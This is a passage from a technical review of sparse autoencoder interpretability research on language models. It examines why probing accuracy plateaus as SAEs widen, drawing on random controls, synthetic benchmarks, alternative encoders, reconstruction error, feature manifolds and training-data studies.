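The percentages imply a chance accuracy of about 0.2. With chance set at 0.5, as in the frozen-decoder comparison above, the share at $m=1$ would be 86%.

The unembedding matrix is a trained part of the language model, so this dictionary is not a random control. When Nalagatla and colleagues applied their sign method to three models with random weights, it could detect at most 11 of 175 test concepts. Their probing result therefore suggests that, for these tasks, training an SAE adds little to what someone can read from the model's own weights, not that any dictionary would work.

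The trained SAE's lead shrinks as $m$ grows, the opposite of what usually happened with the frozen controls. Nalagatla and colleagues attribute this to their dictionary containing groups of related tokens but nothing like "sports article", so a one-latent probe does worse, while a larger probe can add up several groups of sports words. Both dictionaries are also about 95% accurate at $m=20$ and 50, which leaves little room for a lead.

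The evidence comes from only four datasets, covering news topics, encyclopaedia categories, professions and the languages of parliamentary texts, with three seeds for each. The team calculated its margins of error as if these 12 results were independent, which gives a deficit of 0.054 ± 0.028 at $m=1$. But the three seeds for each dataset test the same task. If they agreed perfectly, the margin for new datasets would be roughly ±0.08, and the deficit would no longer be distinguishable from zero.

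The result also depends on the layer and on how the team prepares the activations. At layer 5, the sign dictionary fell further behind as $m$ rose from 1 to 10 and was still 0.032 behind at $m=50$, by which point it had caught up at the three later layers. The team subtracts an average activation before taking signs. Averaging over running text instead of single tokens cut the deficit at $m=1$ from 0.059 to 0.018 on two datasets.

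The most relevant comparison for the width question uses an SAE with 262,144 latents, sixteen times as wide. On two of the datasets, it had no statistically clear lead over the sign dictionary at any probe size. The team did not compare the wide and narrow SAEs directly, so this result can't show how much the extra latents helped. It does show that a very wide trained dictionary can have no measurable advantage over an untrained one on such tasks.

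The study also measures selection bias directly. The researchers took random sets of 50 tokens, which share no concept, and looked for the single activation dimension whose sign best separated each set from other tokens. On a scale where 0.5 means no information, the 95th percentile of the best dimension's score was 0.63 to 0.65 across four models. They used this figure as the threshold that a real concept had to exceed.

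### SAEs trained on untrained models

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. A language model then wrote descriptions of a sample of latents, and the team measured how well each description predicted when its latent was active.

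In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained originals. They failed only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. Giving a token the same vector each time was therefore enough to produce latents that are easy to describe, even in an untrained model.

A random network may preserve sparse structure that is already in its input. If the input is $x=Dc$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and few entries of $c$ are non-zero, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)c$. This changes the directions but leaves the sparse list $c$ intact, so an SAE can still be trained to recover it. Heap and colleagues found some support for this in small simulations, where random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser, and they left open which effect matters more.

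Latents from random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens at later layers. The average description score didn't reflect this difference.

Heap and colleagues compared descriptions and reconstruction but not probes, so their results are not direct evidence about probing scores. But many probing tasks concern a two-word phrase or the language of a text, and latents for individual tokens could account for much of the score on those. Tasks about entailment or belief states should depend more on what the model has computed. Running the 113 tasks on a random transformer would show how much of each score comes from the tokens alone, and a wider SAE could hardly improve the score on a task that the tokens already solve.

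### Massive activations

Reconstruction scores separate trained SAEs from frozen ones, but they have a confound of their own. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions and at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these can put 70% to 99.9% of a middle layer's variance along a single direction. An SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, which hides its errors elsewhere. If the direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, then

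$$\text{unexplained share outside the direction}\approx\frac{\text{reported unexplained share}}{1-w}$$

For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, the right-hand side is about 890 times the reported figure. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside that one direction.

Massive activations also distort rankings of which latents matter most to the language model. In five of the models Delisle and Tan studied, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no match when they retrained the same SAE with a different seed. In those models, different runs had rebuilt the dominant direction from different sets of latents.

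To correct this, they removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back to the output. The error on the rest of the activation fell by between 0.8% and 33.9%, depending on the model. They then compared the old and new SAEs using 20-latent probes on four text-classification tasks. Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model, although individual results moved by up to three points in either direction.

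Massive activations are therefore an unlikely cause of flat probing scores. A value that is about the same on every text carries little information about a label, so the latents that reconstruct it should mostly be low in a ranking by association with the label. The SAEs used for the main width curve are also among the least affected. In the public Gemma Scope SAEs, the error outside the dominant direction is only slightly larger than the reported error.

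Reducing reconstruction error by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B barely improved the probes. Either the tasks didn't depend on the newly recovered information, or the test was too coarse to detect a small benefit, and four tasks are too few to tell which.

### Ceilings and noise

A test can't detect improvement on tasks that are already solved, and dense probes nearly solve about a third of the tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues sampled. Nalagatla and colleagues could identify a text's language with 0.999 accuracy from two SAE latents. Chanin saw the same ceiling in artificial data, where the latents can be checked against the true features. With 16-latent probes, almost every trained SAE detected single features with accuracy above 0.99. Across these SAEs, the average cosine between decoder directions and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so probing could hardly distinguish the best from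 the worst.

The frozen controls help show how far apart random and trained latents score on SAEBench. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at $m=1$, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.029 above the best control, which is less than Chanin's threshold of 0.035 for a reliable difference between two single runs. Comparing single runs could therefore fail to distinguish a trained SAE from a partly random one, let alone an SAE with 16,000 latents from one with 65,000. At $m=5$ the lead is 0.052 and the threshold is 0.012, so the gap is wide enough for about four distinguishable levels.

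Even this is optimistic, because Chanin's thresholds cover only the noise from repeating the evaluation on one SAE. At $m=1$, the trained SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.026 across Korznikov and colleagues' three seeds, about three times that noise, probably because retraining also changes the latents. So SAEBench's narrow range of one-latent scores is weak evidence that its SAEs have equally good latents.

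The flat curve of Kantamneni and colleagues is harder to dismiss as noise. Chanin found their collection of tasks the most reliable of the measures tested, partly because it has so many datasets. It clearly separated four SAEs that differed in design and L0. Among four similar Matryoshka SAEs, it detected a small difference at $m=1$ and $m=5$ that SAEBench's one-latent probes did not detect. The measures in Chanin's audit ranked these similar SAEs almost independently of one another, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four dissimilar ones.

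A large effect of width should therefore have been visible on the 113 datasets, at least on the tasks that dense probes don't already solve. The easy tasks could still hide a small effect. Korznikov and colleagues ran their controls only on SAEBench's tasks. Scoring frozen SAEs of several widths on each of the 113 datasets would show which tasks can detect better latents, and the width comparison could then be limited to those tasks.

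## Tests with known features, better encoders and more data

If insensitive tasks don't fully explain why probe performance stays flat as SAEs get wider on the 113 datasets, the cause may be the SAEs themselves. Extra latents won't help a probe if training gives them the wrong directions, if the encoder activates them on the wrong inputs, or if the SAE trains on too little text. Researchers can check an SAE's latents directly on artificial activations, whose true features are known.

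### Artificial activations with 16,384 known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a generator far larger than the 50-feature examples in their earlier paper *Sparse but Wrong*. They first fix 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions. Each direction has a cosine of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. The generator then makes each activation in three steps:

1. It decides which features are present. The most common has a 40% chance and the rarest 0.05%, and some features tend to occur together.
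2. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A child feature can be present only with its parent, and only one child of each parent can be present at a time.
3. It gives each remaining feature a strength, typically between 4 and 5, and adds up the directions multiplied by their strengths.

An activation contains 34 features on average. Every feature is a fixed direction, as SAEs assume, so a design that fails this test is unlikely to work on a language model.

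The team trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each, at L0 values from 15 to 45. They matched every latent to the feature whose direction it most resembled and counted any value above zero as a detection. Matryoshka SAEs had the best average F1, about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Supervised logistic probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974.

The two scores aren't quite comparable. The team tuned each probe's cut-off to maximise F1 but left the latents' cut-off at zero, which matters a great deal for rare features. Suppose a feature is present on 1% of inputs, and a latent fires on 99% of those inputs and on 0.25% of the rest. A fifth of its detections are false, and its F1 is 0.88. On a balanced probing task, the same latent would be more than 99% accurate. In the 113-dataset study, the classes were usually balanced and a logistic regression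 set the cut-off, so a 0.09 gap in F1 here could correspond to almost no gap in that study.

The result shows that SAEs can do worse than supervised probes even when every feature is a direction. A similar shortfall on a language model is therefore no evidence that the model stores its concepts as something other than directions. The activations still contained the information, since the supervised probes had an average AUC of 0.9999.

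Language-model SAEs may fall short for different reasons. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate, so the generator's settings are guesses. They also gave their SAEs one latent for every four features because they assumed that SAEs for language models are always too narrow. Feature hedging alone would lower the F1 at that width. All of their SAEs had 4,096 latents, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap a wider SAE would close.

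*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) did vary the width in a smaller experiment, which trained 200 ReLU SAEs on artificial activations with 256 features in 64 dimensions. The SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but none recovered all the features. In most settings, the typical feature's best match among the decoder directions had a cosine between 0.5 and 0.7. Doubling the training time in one setting raised this cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729, while doubling the number of latents from 256 to 512 in another raised it from 0.57 to 0.71. By the formula for random alignment used earlier, closer chance matches from the extra directions would account for only about 0.02 of that increase.

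These SAEs were hardly sparse. Between 75 and 123 latents were active on a typical input, counting even tiny values, whereas the input had only 64 dimensions and about four to eight features. With more active latents than dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct an activation from almost any set of directions, so training it to reconstruct activations does little to make it find the right ones. The experiment is a good reason to be cautious about reconstruction scores, but it is weak evidence about SAEs for language models, which usually have far fewer active latents than dimensions.

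### Separating the encoder from the dictionary

An SAE can fail because its decoder directions, together called the dictionary, are wrong, or because its encoder activates the wrong latents. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, separated these causes by replacing the encoder with an older method, iterative sparse coding. This method has no trained encoder. For each activation $x$, it searches for the latents that minimise

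$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x-W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The algorithm they used, FISTA, works as follows:

1. Set every latent to zero.
2. Rebuild the activation from the current latents and compute the missing part, $x-W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z$.
3. Change each latent by a step size $\eta$ times the overlap between its direction and the missing part.
4. Move each latent towards zero by $\eta\lambda$, stopping at zero.
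5. Return to step 2 until the latents settle.

FISTA also adds momentum, which carries each round a little further in the direction of the last change and so speeds up the search.

For example, suppose the directions of two latents have a cosine of 0.6 and an activation consists of the first direction alone. An encoder that only measures overlap gives the latents values of 1 and 0.6, so the second looks active although its concept is absent. The iterative method (without momentum, with $\eta=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.1$) gives 0.45 and 0.25 after one round. As the first latent grows, it accounts for more of the activation and leaves less for the second. After five rounds the values are 0.77 and 0.10, and by the tenth the second latent is zero. The first settles at 0.9, slightly below 1 because of the penalty.

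With only two latents, a trained encoder could avoid the false activation by setting the second latent's encoder row at right angles to the first direction. But in a dictionary with many more latents than dimensions, no encoder row can be at right angles to all the other directions.

The team tested the methods on artificial activations with 50 to 10,000 concepts. They withheld some combinations of concepts from training and then tested whether a classifier on the latents could still detect one concept in the new combinations:

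| Dictionary | How the latents are computed | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| The true directions | FISTA | About 0.97 accuracy at every size |
| Learned by an SAE | The SAE's encoder | No consistent advantage over a dense probe |
| Learned by an SAE | FISTA | Little better than with the SAE's encoder |
| Learned together with FISTA | FISTA | 0.92 accuracy with up to 500 concepts, against 0.83 for a dense probe; falls behind it at larger sizes |

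With the SAE's dictionary, a better encoder hardly helped, but the same encoder did very well with the true directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the limiting factor.

More data didn't fix the SAEs either. With 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, about 1,000 training examples were enough to raise the average correlation between the latents of a dictionary learned with FISTA and the true concepts from about 0.5 to 0.98. The SAEs stayed well below 0.98 as their training set grew. With 5,000 concepts, however, the directions learned with FISTA had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and the method recovered concepts about as poorly as the SAEs did.

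The encoder could still be the cause of a poor dictionary, though. An SAE's encoder and decoder train together, so when the encoder activates the wrong latents, the decoder directions for those latents get the wrong updates. Replacing the encoder after training doesn't fix those directions.

On real activations, the advantage of the FISTA-learned dictionary was small. The team trained dictionaries with 16,384 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and fitted classifiers to the latents on eight text-classification datasets. Average accuracy was 95.8% for the FISTA-learned dictionary, 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for a dense probe. The FISTA-learned dictionary beat the SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points. These are easy tasks of a familiar kind, and they don't test new combinations of concepts, which produced the largest differences on the artificial data.

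### BeFOND from 16,000 to 524,000 latents

If poor dictionaries cause the plateau, a method that learns better dictionaries should keep improving with width, as BeFOND did on Gemma-2-2B. Its accuracy with one latent on the 113 datasets rose from 0.771 with a width of 16,384 latents to 0.789 with 524,288, while BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs gained only about 0.006.

Vafaii and colleagues prove that an encoder needs some competition between overlapping latents to give exact probabilities that features are present. BeFOND and FISTA both have this competition. Most SAE encoders compute each latent from a single weighted sum of the activation, so when two features overlap, these encoders can't, in general, give the exact probability that one of them is present.

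Competition isn't enough by itself, however. Vafaii and colleagues also tested another iterative method, which learned its dictionary with a standard optimiser. At 524,288 latents its accuracy was 0.751, below that of the ordinary SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* also includes an iterative design, Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick one latent at a time and subtract its contribution before picking the next. They reconstructed the artificial activations better than any other design, but scored poorly on F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more of the variance, but their latents matched the features less well. The SAEs had used accidental overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction.

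BeFOND also changes how an SAE learns rare features, which matter more as the SAE widens. Under ordinary gradient descent, a latent's direction improves only on inputs where the latent is active, so the direction for a feature on one token in 10,000 improves about 100 times more slowly than the direction for a feature on one token in 100. Common SAE optimisers correct for this difference only partly. BeFOND divides it out, at least under the idealised conditions of the proof. On a version of *SynthSAEBench* with one latent for every feature, BeFOND detected the rarest quarter of the features better than the standard SAEs did.

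The gain in probing is real but modest, at less than 0.004 for each doubling of width. The total rise of 0.018 is several times 0.004, which is a reliable difference on these datasets according to Chanin's audit. The standard SAEs' rise of 0.006 is also slightly above 0.004, so their curve is nearly flat but does rise. With five latents, the methods were closer together, and their ranking on AUC and F1 changed with width.

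The difference was larger on RAVEL, a test of causal editing like the one with Paris and Japan. BeFOND's score rose from 0.786 to 0.827 as width increased, while the best standard SAE trained on the same amount of text scored 0.748 at the largest size. Probing may be less sensitive than editing to improvements in the latents.

David Chanin co-wrote both *SynthSAEBench* and the BeFOND paper, and David Klindt co-wrote the BeFOND paper and *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. The three papers' shared conclusion that dictionaries are the problem is therefore less independent than it would be if they had no authors in common.

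### Reconstruction error that stays as width grows

Engels, a lead author of the 113-dataset study, had earlier looked for what SAEs fail to capture. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, took their lead from the constant term in OpenAI's scaling law, and split the error into two parts:

$$x-\hat{x}=Bx+r$$

Here $B$ is the matrix that best predicts the error from the activation $x$, and $r is the part of the error that no matrix can predict from $x$. If an SAE has no latents for some directions, the error contains the activation's components along those directions, which a matrix can compute from $x$. The linear part, $Bx$, should therefore shrink as a wider SAE adds latents for the missing directions.

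In the middle layers studied, widening the SAE at a fixed L0 reduced the total error but left $r$ almost unchanged. The linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the error's variance across SAEs, and this share was smaller in wider SAEs. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

The two parts seem to differ in kind. The team trained a new SAE on each part, and the one trained on $r$ reconstructed its input less well and had latents that were harder to describe. A more careful search for the active latents, with the dictionary unchanged, reduced $r$ only slightly. This agrees with Barin-Pacela and colleagues' finding that a better encoder can do little with an existing dictionary.

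Rearranging the equation gives $\hat{x}=(I-B)x-r$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. For a linear probe on the reconstruction, $r$ acts as noise, and widening the SAE doesn't remove it. This is only an indirect reason to expect a plateau, because a sparse probe takes the latents as input, not $\hat{x}$. The noise also hurts classification only if it lies along a direction that separates the classes.

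One of the middle layers was layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where Kantamneni and colleagues measured their flat width curve, and both teams used SAEs from Gemma Scope. Like the probing scores there, the nonlinear error hardly changed with width but improved as L0 rose. The shared pattern is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that one caused the other, since a higher L0 helps a probe in several ways. One could test this by comparing, for each dataset, how much of $r$ lies along the dense probe's direction with how far the sparse probe falls short of the dense one.

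### How latents can tile a curved feature

The artificial benchmarks assume that each feature is a single direction. Some features may instead be curved surfaces, called feature manifolds. The simplest is a circle, and Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular representations in language models. A 2025 workshop paper by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, examines how such features affect SAE scaling.

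Suppose a feature can take any position on a circle of radius one, like the time on a clock face, and the SAE may use only one latent for it at a time. With $n$ evenly spaced latents, each one covers an arc, and the reconstruction is exact only at the arc's centre. The average squared error is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{2\pi/n}\right)\approx\frac{\pi^2}{3n^2}$$

The latents tile the circle. More tiles always improve the reconstruction, so the SAE can keep spending latents on a feature it has already found:

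| Latents on the circle | Average squared error | Accuracy of a one-latent probe for half the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 0.56 |
| 32 | 0.003 | 0.53 |

The last column is for a balanced label that is positive on half of the circle, such as morning against afternoon on a 24-hour clock. Each time the number of tiles doubles, one latent covers a smaller share of the positives, so its accuracy falls towards chance even as the reconstruction improves. A probe that used half of the tiles would be perfect, and a dense probe would need only one direction to separate the two halves.

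Tiling the circle more finely uses latents that could represent new concepts. If the circle is in use on a tenth of all tokens, going from 8 to 16 tiles lowers the error by about 0.0005 per extra latent. A latent for a new concept of strength one, present on one token in 10,000, lowers it by only 0.0001, so training would favour the extra tiles. Going from 16 to 32 tiles lowers the error by about 0.00006 per latent, which is less than the new concept would. A circle would therefore use perhaps a few dozen latents before latents for rarer concepts lowered the error more. Surfaces with more dimensions take many more tiles to cover, and could use a much larger share of a wide SAE.

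A higher L0 weakens the incentive to tile the circle. If two latents can be active at once, four latents, one in each direction along the circle's two axes, can reconstruct every point exactly. Tiling should therefore be worst in very sparse SAEs, which again would make probes improve with L0.

It is uncertain how much tiling happens in practice. The width experiments on Gemma-2-9B and in SAEBench did not count tiles, and *SynthSAEBench* leaves out manifolds, partly because evaluating an SAE on them is difficult. Tiling could explain a flat or falling score for one latent on labels that follow a curved feature, but it's a poor explanation for tasks such as detecting a two-word phrase, which have no obvious curve to tile.

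### Were the wider SAEs undertrained?

Wide SAEs may also have good latents that never finish training. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four SAE designs on three language models, using 5, 25, 50 or 500 million tokens. One-latent probing scores were broadly similar at all four budgets, and smaller budgets sometimes did better.

Their detailed results for two ReLU SAEs with 16,384 latents on Gemma-2-2B suggest a slight benefit from more data:

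| Training tokens | Accuracy, SAE with L0 of about 1,300 to 1,400 | Accuracy, SAE with L0 of about 900 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.756 | 0.791 |
| 25 million | 0.787 | 0.775 |
| 50 million | 0.797 | 0.805 |
| 500 million | 0.805 | 0.808 |

Both SAEs score highest at 500 million tokens, but only the first column's total rise exceeds 0.035, the threshold for a reliable difference on these tasks in Chanin's audit. Almost all of that rise comes before 50 million tokens. These SAEs have unusually many active latents, so they may not be representative of the sparser SAEs in other studies.

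It is unclear what the smaller budgets changed. The paper describes a fixed number of training steps, but also a set-up that uses each selected activation only once. At 2,048 activations per step, 5 million tokens would last about 2,400 steps, while the sparsity penalty takes 5,000 steps to reach full strength. If the smaller runs stopped that early, they never trained under the full penalty, so they differed from the larger runs in more than their data.

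The latents kept changing long after the probing scores had settled. Ghosh and colleagues counted how many latents in each SAE trained on fewer tokens had a close counterpart in the 500-million-token SAE, with a cosine above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder directions. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Random initialization may explain some of the mismatch, because SAEs trained on identical data from different random starts also learn substantially different latents. Still, most of the dictionary changed while the probing scores barely moved, so a stable score is poor evidence that training has finished.

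This study compared budgets at widths of 16,384 and 65,536, so it leaves the question open for SAEs with half a million latents or more. The BeFOND comparison offers a rough check. SAEBench's 16,000-latent SAEs came close to their final scores after 50 million tokens. If the number of tokens needed grows with width as it did in OpenAI's scaling study, an SAE with 524,288 latents would need 400 to 500 million. Vafaii and colleagues trained their standard SAEs on 50 million tokens at every width, so the widest were probably undertrained, which may have flattened their curves.

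But the Gemma Scope SAE of the same width, trained on 8 billion tokens, had a one-latent accuracy of 0.774, equal to that of the Matryoshka SAE trained on 50 million. The two differ in design and in how the researchers prepared the activations, so the match could partly be a coincidence. It still makes a simple shortage of data an unlikely cause of the plateau on these tasks. BeFOND reached the same accuracy after about 6 million tokens, although its repeated inference steps require more computation per token.

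A rare concept that occurs once in a million tokens appears about 50 times in 50 million tokens, 500 times in the 500 million that SAEBench used at every width, and 8,000 times in 8 billion. A very wide SAE has mainly such concepts left to learn, and OpenAI's largest SAE began to develop latents that did well on OpenAI's probing tasks only after about 10 billion tokens. A wide SAE can therefore be fully trained for languages, professions and product reviews, the subjects of most SAEBench probing tasks, while many of its additional latents have barely been trained.
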